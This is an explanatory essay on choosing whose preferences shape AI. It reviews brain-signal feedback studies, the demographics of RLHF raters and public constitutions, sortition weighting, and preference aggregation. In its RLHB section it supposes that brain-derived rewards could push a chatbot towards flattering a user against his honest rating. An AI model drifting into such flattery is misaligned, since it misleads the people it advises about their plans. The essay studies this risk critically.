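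The common currency doesn't solve this problem either. The experiments show that one brain can put snacks and money on a single scale, but not that two brains use the same scale. Even if every brain has such a scale, its units could differ from person to person.

A designer might give up on measuring how strong each preference is and rescale everyone's signals to the same range, so that each person's favourite option scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. This treats people equally in one sense. But suppose a city is choosing between two buses, and Ruth slightly prefers the colour of the first while Sam, who uses a wheelchair, can only board the second. After rescaling, the buses tie, because each scores 1 from one person and 0 from the other.

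Genevsky and colleagues forecast the crowdfunding campaigns by averaging the percentage changes in signal across everyone they had scanned, which is reasonable for a forecast. But if designers used the same unadjusted average to choose an AI's goals, people whose blood flow responds strongly would have more influence than those whose blood flow responds weakly.

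## Has an AI been trained on brain signals of approval?

Since about 2010, researchers have used brain signals to train robots, mostly simulated ones, on simple tasks. The signals indicated that a person watching had noticed a mistake, or that the robot was doing well or badly. Nobody has chosen an AI's goals by averaging brain signals across a population, and nobody appears to have used brain signals to train a chatbot on questions that people disagree about.

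### Turning a noticed mistake into a reward

When a person sees something go wrong, such as a robot reaching for the wrong object, the voltage on her scalp changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. EEG researchers call this an error-related potential. It appears when people notice their own slips and also when they watch a machine make one. A typical experiment turns it into a reward like this:

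1. A person in an EEG cap watches a robot make moves that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and a program learns to tell the two brain responses apart.
2. The robot tries out actions while the person watches.
3. After each action the program looks for an error-related potential. The robot gets a reward of −1 if the program finds one and +1 if it doesn't.
4. The robot gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest average reward.

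Iñaki Iturrate and his colleagues published an early version of this kind of training in 2010. In 2017, Su Kyoung Kim and her colleagues had seven people teach a real robot which of their hand gestures went with which action. Their program detected the brain's error signal with about 90% accuracy.

The robot can learn even when the program is often wrong. At 90% accuracy, a right action earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns −0.8. At 60%, the averages shrink to 0.2 and −0.2, so the robot needs more attempts but still learns the right actions. This works only if the program's errors are random. Error-related potentials seem to depend partly on surprise, and a robot that loses points for surprising people will avoid good moves that nobody expected.

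The signal also shows only that something went wrong, not what the person wanted. She needs a goal in mind before anything can count as a mistake, and in most of these experiments the researchers gave her that goal.

### Watching good and bad play

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University wanted a signal with more than two levels, from a device that tolerates some movement. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, they put an fNIRS device on the foreheads of 25 people aged 19 to 27. The study used three simulated tasks: placing a cube on a mark with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between two flags, and flying a bird between pipes in the game Flappy Bird.

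In the passive version, participants watched a program play. It played well until, at a random point, the researchers made it play badly for the rest of the attempt. The robot arm might carry the cube smoothly to the wrong place, which counted as suboptimal, or jerk about and drop it, which counted as worst-case. In the active version, participants steered. Each person did three or four of the six combinations, for two to five minutes each.

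The researchers cut the recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds, roughly the delay in the blood-flow signal, and labelled each by how well the program or person was playing when the window ended. They trained classifiers to predict the label from the brain data and scored them by F1, which is high only if most of the windows flagged as bad are bad and most of the bad windows are flagged. The average F1 score was 67% for two classes and 46% for three.

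| Training and test data | F1, two classes | F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |
| One person, tested on the same person | 79% | 75% |
| Many people, tested on the same people | 67% | 46% |
| Many people, tested on a new person | 49% | 29% |
| The same, after calibration to the new person | 55% | 41% |

The last two rows average the six conditions. The classifiers did no better than guessing on a new person. Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration, which meant retraining on a fifth of that person's data, raised scores by 17% and 41%. These are relative gains, so the 41% is a rise from about 29 to 41 points. The two-class gain, reported as 17%, is closer to 13% when calculated from the scores in their table.

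Even the scores on familiar people may be too high. Each window started only a second or two after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring windows together when they divided the data, the classifiers were tested on data nearly identical to what they had been trained on. The scores also depend heavily on how the signal is processed. An earlier write-up, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), reported 77% and 72% for the same kind of test, and one classifier's score rose from 72% to 86% when the researchers used fewer features of the signal.

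A button would be much faster and more accurate than the headband. The study didn't include one, but a person who sees a spacecraft crash can press "bad" within a second and will rarely get it wrong. If each brain reading is right 67% of the time, reaching 95% accuracy takes a majority vote among about 21 independent readings. At five seconds or more per reading, that takes at least 105 seconds. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds for a comparison. The argument for the headband is that watching takes less effort than rating, and participants did report a lower workload when they watched, though some called it boring.

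The classifiers' training labels came from how well the game was going, not from whether participants approved of it, and nobody asked them what they thought. If a participant enjoyed the crashes, the classifier would have learned to label her enjoyment "bad".

### Did the signal improve a robot?

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) then used the recordings of 21 people from the robot-arm task to teach a simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. "Offline" means that nobody wore a headband during the training. The arm practised on its own and also learned from the recorded movements, each paired with a classifier's estimate of how good it was.

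The researchers tried adding the estimate in three places. When they added it to the reward, the arm did about as well as without it. When they used it to decide which recorded movements the arm should rehearse most, the arm improved modestly. The clear improvement came from adjusting the arm's Q-values, which are its running estimates of how well things will turn out if it takes a given action. The adjustment is roughly

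new estimate = (old estimate + confidence × typical estimate for that class) × β

where β is a setting that the researchers choose. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the classifier is 70% sure that the move was good, and good moves typically have an estimate of 3. With β at 1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1. If bad moves typically have an estimate of 0.5 and the classifier is 70% sure that the move was bad, it is only 2.35. The arm therefore becomes keener on moves that the classifier likes.

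The policy performed better with the brain signal than that of an arm given the same recorded movements without it. When the researchers randomly corrupted the classifier's output, the improvement shrank, which suggests that it came from the signal and not from a side effect of the adjustment. The recordings helped only early in training, until the arm was succeeding in about a fifth of its attempts.

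The comparison slightly favors the brain signal, because the main results use the best-performing β and the ordinary arm has no setting to tune. Each curve also averages only five training runs. A bigger problem is that the researchers trained the classifier on their own labels of good and bad moves. The brain signal was therefore a noisy version of information they already had, and they could presumably have trained a better arm on the labels directly. They acknowledge that the labels may not match what participants thought, and that they haven't compared the method with other human feedback. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a weak signal of this kind, but it doesn't show whether people's brains supplied anything the researchers didn't already know.

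### Fine-tuning on moral reasoning

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to human values in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used fMRI recordings from an earlier study in which people read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each act from 1 to 4. They then trained language models to predict the brain activity from the story, hoping the models would process moral questions more like people do.

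The main measure was a brain score. To calculate it, researchers give the model the same stories and record its internal activity. They fit a formula that predicts activity in 1,024 parts of the brain from the model's activity, then test it on stories they held back. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and real brain activity. A score of 0 means the model's activity doesn't help predict the brain's, and a score of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

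The training made no significant difference to how well the models predicted brain activity. DeBERTa, the largest model, scored 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both the brain data and ETHICS, a set of questions with agreed moral answers. BERT-large went from 0.217 to 0.213 and RoBERTa-large from 0.173 to 0.156. The best score corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in brain activity. The models also predicted activity in brain regions associated with morality no better than in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control.

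Accuracy on the ETHICS questions didn't consistently improve either. With the brain data, BERT-large's average rose from 59.2% to 62.0%, but DeBERTa's fell from 64.1% to 52.9%. Results varied so much between runs of the same model that neither difference is meaningful.

This is weak evidence against the idea, because the models were small even for 2024, with at most 864 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and there was only one set of recordings. Even a higher brain score wouldn't have shown that a model had acquired anybody's values. Two people who disagree about whether an act was wrong still read the same words, picture the same scene and work out what the characters intended. Most of their brain activity probably reflects those things, and a model could learn to predict it without learning their verdicts, which the participants had already given as ratings from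 1 to 4.

### Why speech is easier

Brain-tuning, which means training a model to predict brain activity, has worked for speech models. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained two speech models on combined fMRI recordings of three people listening to podcast stories. They then tested how well the models' internal activity predicted the brain activity of listeners left out of the training.

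With an ordinary speech model, researchers need hours of scans from a new person to predict her brain responses well. The brain-tuned models did as well with about a fifth of the data. With all of the data, their predictions were up to 50% better than the ordinary models'. The fivefold saving is in brain scans, and it doesn't mean that a model can learn to understand speech with a fifth of the data. The tuned models did get better at language tasks, though, such as recognising speech sounds.

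Speech has several advantages over moral judgment for brain-tuning. Each of the three listeners heard about 16 hours of stories while the scanner took an image every two seconds. That produced roughly 29,000 images per person, each matched to the sound just played, whereas a whole story yields only one moral judgment. Speech tasks also have right answers, so researchers can check whether brain-tuning has improved a model or only changed it.

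The most important difference between language and values is how much people have in common. People who speak the same language mostly understand the same words in the same way. Moussa and Toneva got better results by training on several people than on one, because what the listeners share is the useful part of the signal and much of the rest is noise. With values, as in Genevsky and colleagues' forecasts, keeping only what people share discards their disagreements. A model trained that way on responses to a story about abortion might capture the story's meaning very well but fail to capture that its readers disagree.

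Brain data can teach a model about language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained text models to be bad at predicting brain activity while staying equally good at predicting words. These models generally did worse on a set of more than 200 language tests than models given the same training with the brain images in shuffled order, though the results for GPT-2, an older model, were weaker and less consistent. Experiments on values would also need a shuffled control like this one, to separate the effect of the brain data from the effect of extra training.

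### Reinforcement learning from human brain

Donoso proposes adding brain signals to RLHF, under the name reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB). It would go roughly like this:

1. People rate a model's answers as usual, but wear an EEG cap or lie in an fMRI scanner while they do it.
2. Researchers extract a number for each answer from brain regions associated with value, such as the ventral striatum.
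3. They train a second program to predict this number for answers that nobody has seen in a scanner, just as a reward model predicts ratings.
4. They train the AI to score well on both.

In simplified form, the AI tries to maximise

rating score + α × brain value − β × drift from the starting model

The first and last terms are ordinary RLHF. The middle term adds the brain value, weighted by α. Suppose the reward model gives answer A 2.0 and answer B 1.8, their brain values are 0.1 and 0.6, and both stay equally close to the starting model. A scores higher when α is 0.3 (2.03 to 1.98), but B scores higher when α is 0.5 (2.10 to 2.05). The designers therefore have to decide how much a person's brain signals can override what she said, and they can't get that answer from brain recordings.

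Donoso argues that everything a person does voluntarily starts in her brain, but that much of what happens there never shows up in what she does. A brain recording might reveal that she hesitated, how confident she was, or that she found one answer much better when the form let her say only that it was better. Donoso suggests that designers could, for example, give more weight to confident ratings or ask for more ratings of answers that surprised people.

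Brains certainly contain more information than ratings, but it's an open question whether a cap or scanner can pick up any of the extra information, and whether that information is about what people value. In Genevsky and colleagues' crowdfunding experiment, adding brain data to people's ratings did not improve predictions of their choices. Recordings of one person also vary a lot between sessions, and activity in a brain region associated with value can have other causes. Donoso replies that training an AI requires only group averages, which tolerate more noise than individual readings. Averaging addresses random noise, but the averaged activity could still reflect something other than value.

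Donoso also argues that some of these signals have the advantage of being automatic, which makes them more immediate and objective than a rating. But people often have good reasons for overruling their first reaction. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his business plan won't work. He is disappointed, thinks it over, and rates the answer highly because it is honest and useful. If the brain value reflects his disappointment, RLHB would push the chatbot towards flattery despite his high rating. Donoso would also record signs of effort and self-control, which might help designers spot such cases, but they would still have to decide whether the man's rating or his disappointment should count for more.

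Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, does not test the proposal, but he cites one experiment as possible early evidence. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people's EEG while they looked at computer-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best program predicted the answer with 81% accuracy from about two seconds of EEG before the press. If it predicted dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the request and the system made a new image.

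This system never changed the models' weights, so no AI learned anything lasting from the brain signals. The researchers discarded trials in which people changed their answer when asked again, which removed the cases where a rating is least informative and a brain signal might have helped most. They also treated the button press as the correct answer, so the program could at best match it. That would still be valuable to someone who can't press a button, such as a person with advanced motor neurone disease. Zhang and colleagues have such users in mind, though their ten participants were healthy. But matching the button press doesn't support Donoso's claim that brains reveal something missing from ratings.

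Testing that claim requires a standard other than the ratings given on the spot. Researchers could train three reward models on the same ratings: one without brain data, one with it, and one with each brain signal attached to the wrong answer. A month later, after the raters had lived with the chatbot's advice, researchers could ask them which answers they were glad to have had. If the model with the real brain data predicted this best, the recordings would contain useful information. A fourth model should get the extra ratings that the recording budget could have bought, because Donoso accepts that brain data are worth collecting only if they are cheaper than behavioural data or contain information that behaviour can't reveal.

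His own plan starts more cheaply, with existing programs that predict brain responses. Researchers would then add simple EEG recordings to RLHF sessions that are already taking place, and collect larger datasets only if the early results are good. The first stage is limited because a program that predicts an average brain's response to a text can't reveal what a particular rater left unsaid.

### Cost, consent and law

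Donoso expects EEG to add little to the cost of an RLHF session, and fMRI to add much more. University scanners often cost several hundred dollars an hour to use. An hour at $500 costs as much as 1,000 ratings at 50 cents each, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example.

Consent is a harder problem than money. A rater can decide what to write on a form, but not how her brain responds to a picture. Recordings also differ enough between people that removing a name may not make them anonymous. Donoso says that raters would need stronger consent procedures and protection for freedom of thought. He also argues for collecting recordings because researchers may later be able to extract new information from them, but this means a rater can't know what she is agreeing to reveal, which gives her a reason to refuse. The Tufts researchers, who recorded people playing simple games, excluded two of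 their 25 participants for "technical difficulties or non-consent to the release of their neural data", so at least one may have had this concern.

Legal protection for brain data is uneven. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which calls on governments to protect mental privacy and require informed consent for the use of neural data. Chile had already gone further, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of the company's headsets.

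In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws weren't written with RLHB in mind, and Colorado's might not apply to a company that paid raters to wear EEG caps and trained a reward model on the recordings. It covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, and the state's privacy act generally excludes people acting as employees. California's law covers workers, but it mostly lets people limit how a company uses their neural data and doesn't require the company to ask first.

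Stricter consent rules would protect raters but also change whose brains the AI learns from, because people who distrust technology companies would be the most likely to refuse. Donoso adds that high costs could concentrate the recordings in rich regions, though he hopes that universal features of the human brain would partly make up for this. That might be true for hearing or vision, where a few people's brains can represent many, but a few dozen volunteers from Lausanne or Boston are much less likely to represent everyone else's views on how a chatbot should talk about religion.

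## Who is asked today, and does asking a fairer sample change the AI?

Ordinary RLHF also takes its values from small and unusual groups. OpenAI surveyed the labellers it hired to compare summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They came from a range of countries, ages and ethnic groups, but leaned White and American. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI used about 40 labellers from the online work platforms Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

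Those 40 people judged the answers, but customers trying out an earlier version of the language model wrote most of the questions. The appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists 33,207 prompts for training the reward model, 80% of which came from these customers. If none of the prompts were about euthanasia, the labellers' views on it couldn't affect the reward model.

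It's harder to find out who rates answers today, because companies publish little about it. Some feedback comes from volunteers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a volunteer effort that drew over 13,000 people working in 35 languages, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two anonymous chatbots. But the ratings on a site open to everyone come mostly from people who enjoy testing chatbots.

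Reward models seem to favour some people's opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that the models' opinions matched those of several demographic groups poorly, and that the models sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a particular group's side didn't fix this. A reward model also picks up opinions from the text it was first trained on, so the raters may not be the cause.

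### PRISM's recruits

PRISM is unusual because it links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited its 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the UK and the US, they could recruit samples that roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific had too few workers elsewhere to do this, so they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each world region a similar number of people. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average.

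The quotas balanced the regions but not the countries within them. In the Middle Eastern group, 94% of participants were from Israel. Kirk and colleagues collected the data in November and December 2023, and some participants raised the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked to discuss something controversial. A designer who used PRISM to learn what people in the Middle East think of a chatbot's answers on that conflict would mostly be learning what Israelis think.

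Participants also had to be fluent in English and use a laptop or desktop computer. The computer requirement excludes people who go online only by phone, as many do in poorer countries. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample still leans White, Western and educated. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had similar limits. It recruited Prolific workers in several languages, but education levels differed between the language groups, and there were too few Chinese participants to balance them. Many Prolific workers are also experienced at evaluating AI, and unlike ordinary users, they have a financial reason to pay attention.

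Kirk and colleagues used their data to test whether it matters who is asked. They found which of 21 language models each group of participants rated highest on average, then checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Groups of men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well.

The choices of a group of 100 white people satisfied the population as a whole better than those of a representative group of 100, but satisfied people who weren't white less well. Presumably the white group agreed more among themselves and so picked the majority's favourite more reliably. A designer who looked only at average satisfaction would choose the all-white group.

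The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters affects which model wins. But the groups chose between finished models, so the experiment can't show how much training on a different sample's ratings would change a model.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which designers write a list of principles and a model judges answers by them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the American public to write the list instead:

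1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It couldn't do the same for race.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants submitted 1,127.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution can't satisfy, such as keeping the AI up to date with the news. This left 275.
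4. A program divided participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored every statement by how well both groups liked it.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

The score in the fourth step is called group-aware consensus:

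consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The cutoff turned out to be 0.723. If 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and fails. Group A had about two-thirds of the participants, so roughly 83% of all participants would have agreed with that statement. The rule is meant to stop a large group from imposing its views on a small one.

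The sample was less representative than the quotas suggest. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without the screen had produced poor data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But that leaves a large minority who may have been excluded, and AI will affect them too. Participants also saw only some of the statements. They cast 38,252 votes, so the statements that were kept received at most about 139 votes each on average.

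Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and asked for an AI that is accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution hadn't specifically mentioned.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, with a relatively large advantage for disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure that it wasn't, while the other model declined to answer.

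Surprisingly, the public's model expressed opinions that were 2–3 percentage points less like those of Americans, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to give political opinions more often. Apparently people want an impartial chatbot more than one that shares their politics, so training an AI to imitate the public's opinions would not have given the public what it asked for.

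The experiment shows that a different constitution changes an AI at least a little, but not that a fair sample matters, because the comparison was with a list written by a company. A thousand unrepresentative people might have asked for impartiality and accessibility too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other attempt at a more participatory Constitutional AI, and they note that this one covered only people in the US.

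### Public advice at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the behaviour of OpenAI's models and some proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt that August. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US, ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts and explained their rankings. They could write in their own language but had to read English.

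The company also had one of its models rank the answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure only roughly measures public agreement with the Model Spec, because the model had also learned from human preferences and may have relied on them where the Model Spec was vague.

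Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One worry was that looser rules might allow mass political manipulation, which a participant ranking single answers had no reason to consider. That seems a fair reason to overrule people, but it means the public had only an advisory role. OpenAI also acknowledges that it never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

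OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want the public to have a say much earlier, starting with whether anyone should build an AI for a particular purpose at all. In their exercises, OpenAI and Anthropic asked only how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build one.

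### Correcting a skewed sample

Designers who can't recruit a representative sample can adjust the one they have. Suppose 80% of annotators are young, compared with 40% of the population. If 70% of the young annotators approve of an answer, and 30% of the others do, then

raw approval = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

weighted approval = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The answer has gone from majority approval to majority disapproval, and nobody has changed their mind.

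To get the second figure, designers multiply each person's rating by a weight, which is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here a young annotator counts as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 of a person, and an older one as 0.6/0.2 = 3 people. The cost is precision, which statisticians express as an effective sample size:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

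With 1,000 annotators, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500. The designers have paid for 1,000 ratings, but their estimate is about as uncertain as one from a random sample of 500, because 200 people now carry 60% of the total weight.

Weighting also depends on those 200 people resembling other older people. If they are all crowdworkers who spend their days testing chatbots, a weight of 3 gives older crowdworkers more influence but still doesn't represent a retired farmer who has never used a chatbot.

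Another method is to choose a balanced panel. Designers set quotas, such as 60 older people in a panel of 100, and then draw members at random from everyone eligible. This is called sortition, and governments use it to select citizens' assemblies. With the same pool of 800 young and 200 older annotators, each young person has a 40/800 or 5% chance of selection, and each older person has a 60/200 or 30% chance. An older person's chance is six times as high, the same ratio as between the weights of 3 and 0.5, so a given person has the same influence on average under both methods. A panel discards the other 900 people's ratings, but its members can meet and discuss the question, which isn't possible when designers only reweight existing ratings.

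When there are many quotas, somebody has to choose among the lotteries that meet them. A method called LEXIMIN picks the lottery that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then does the same for the next smallest, and so on. People who fall into the same category for every quota get the same chance.

### Sortition-weighted RLHF

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether such corrections change the trained model. They used PRISM's ratings and set quotas for US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

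They then trained versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and compared five versions. One had no training on PRISM, one was trained on all raters with each comparison weighted equally, and one was trained on PRISM's US sample. The "hard panel" version was trained only on the 145 people drawn in the lottery. The "soft panel" version was trained on everyone in the pool with a chance of selection, weighted by that chance.

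Sana and colleagues tested the five models on the 75 principles from Huang and colleagues' public constitution. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times per question. The table shows the results for the largest Llama model they used, with about 8 billion parameters. The last column is calculated from the dataset sizes and the length of training.

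| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Other models beaten, on average (out of 4) | Times each comparison was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 | About 20 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 | About 12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 | About 2 |
| All raters | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 | 2 |
| No PRISM training | – | – | 1.49 | – |

The hard panel's model beat the one trained on all raters in 61.8% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%). The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback produces models that better reflect the public's values.

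Their own results give a strong reason to doubt that demographic balance caused the improvement. They prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if balance were the cause, the soft panel should have shown much of the improvement too. But the soft panel's model beat the one trained on all raters only 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%). Even that small gain may have another cause, because the soft panel also stopped raters who had made many comparisons from counting more than others.

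The hard panel may have done so well by luck, since the researchers trained on only one such panel. The confidence intervals cover variation in the judge's rankings but not variation between panels. Repetition may also explain the result. Every model received the same number of training steps, so those with less data were trained on each comparison more often, and the order of the models in the table follows the number of repeats. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel and US models for fewer steps, so that all four models had changed by about the same amount, and the order stayed the same. But the hard panel's comparisons were still repeated more, at about 12 times each, compared with about seven for the US sample and two for the others. Training on 145 people chosen without quotas would be a simple check.

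The panel also wasn't very American. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US part of PRISM, and 27 were in the UK part. Someone from another continent could fill an American quota by being a married Christian of the right age. Yet the model trained on this panel did better than the one trained on PRISM's US sample, which is hard to explain if the test measured how well each model reflected American values.

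The test probably couldn't measure the effect of a fairer sample well. The public constitution contains only statements that both of Huang and colleagues' opinion groups liked, so it leaves out most of the questions on which a fairer sample would matter. GPT-5.2's judgments may also simply reflect which chatbot was more fluent. A better experiment would train models on many balanced and unbalanced panels and have people from different groups judge the results, including answers about abortion and religion. Until someone does that, Kirk and colleagues' experiment with finished models is better evidence than this one that the choice of raters matters.

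### Groups too small to appear

About one person in a thousand is born profoundly deaf. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain one such person on average, but

P(none in the sample) = (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

A researcher would need a sample of about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including even one deaf person. Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. If the sample contains one deaf person, her answers have to represent the whole group. Deaf people disagree strongly about cochlear implants, for example, and an AI that learned from only one of them would learn one side of the argument.

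Quotas can also leave out small groups. On a panel of 145, a group that makes up one in a thousand people would get about a seventh of a seat. Sana and colleagues set no quota for people recorded as "Other". In PRISM's ethnic groupings, that category includes Indigenous people and people who identify as Middle Eastern or Arab, so if Sana and colleagues kept those groupings, their lottery could have left out either group.

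The remedy is to recruit extra people from small groups. Designers could add 100 deaf people to a sample of 1,000 and find out what they think and where they disagree. To estimate what the public thinks, designers would then have to weight those 100 people's answers down to a thousandth of the total. The extra recruits therefore hardly change the average, but they help designers notice a serious problem they would miss by looking only at the average.

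### Do demographic traits stand in for values?

Quotas for age and race are based on the assumption that these traits are related to what people value. PRISM suggests that they are, though loosely. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people talked to chatbots about gender more than men did, and that people outside the US asked about abortion less often than Americans. About 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people with very different backgrounds often asked the same questions, and people who asked the same question still preferred different answers.

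Raters' traits seem even more weakly connected to judgments about harm, since they explained very little of the variation in PluriHarms. A panel can therefore match the census closely and still have too many people on one side of a dispute. Sana and colleagues accept that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

Meeting each quota separately can also produce the wrong combinations. A panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 60, yet have no women over 60. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) examined a related problem in language models that imitate demographic groups. Fine-tuning on data from different groups brought a model's answers to individual survey questions closer to people's real answers than prompting did. But neither method reproduced the correlations between people's answers, such as how someone's view on one moral question predicts their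 view on another.

Designers could set quotas for opinions as well. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly that met in 2020, balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change. This works well when designers know in advance which disagreement matters. For a general-purpose chatbot, there are thousands of possible disagreements, and people may have no settled opinion on many of them.

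Demographic quotas are still useful even if demographics predict opinions poorly. Huang and colleagues argue that people who suffer most from a harm are well placed to recognise it. A wheelchair user may agree with everyone else about fairness but be the only person on the panel who notices that a chatbot's travel advice only works for people who can climb stairs. So it makes sense to base some quotas on who has the most at stake, not only on who is likely to disagree.

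### Who ends up in brain studies?

By these standards, brain-imaging samples do much worse than PRISM. Santaniello and colleagues recruited their headband wearers with flyers and online notices, and got 14 women and 11 men, none of them over 27. Women and men are well balanced, but a designer can't use weighting to estimate how a 60-year-old's brain would have responded, because the sample includes nobody that age. Even a random sample of 25 people would have about a 36% chance of including no one from a group that made up 4% of the population.

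Some people can't take part in MRI studies. The scanners use powerful magnets, so researchers usually exclude people with pacemakers, cochlear implants and many other metal devices. People with severe claustrophobia often can't stay in the scanner, and those with a tremor can't lie still enough for a clear image. An ordinary survey might miss a deaf person with a cochlear implant by chance, but an fMRI study's safety rules could exclude them even if they volunteered.

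Wearable EEG and fNIRS devices tend to produce weaker recordings from many Black participants. EEG electrodes need good contact with the scalp, which is harder to achieve through thick, tightly curled or braided hair. fNIRS sends light through skin and hair, and darker pigment absorbs more of it. Researchers routinely discard poor recordings, so a study could meet every quota at recruitment but no longer meet them by the time it trains a model. Keeping the weak recordings isn't enough to restore the balance, because the model will learn less from people whose signals are faint than from people whose signals are clear.

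## How does the way answers are combined decide who counts?

Even with a perfectly representative sample and an equally clear answer from every member, designers could combine the answers in a way that ignores almost half of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises high-school students on getting into college. Its designers ask users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

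To put invented numbers on a case like this, let answer A leave out the grant and answer B explain it. For 60% of students, who can't get the grant, A is better by 1 unit of welfare because it is shorter. For the other 40%, A is worse by 10 units, because they may never find out that they could afford college. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, then

share choosing A = 60%

reward model's gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A

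average change in welfare from A = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

A larger sample would only make the designers more certain of the 0.41, because the comparisons don't record how much each person gains or loses. If the 60% gained 10 and the 40% lost 1, the votes would be identical, but A would raise average welfare by 5.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

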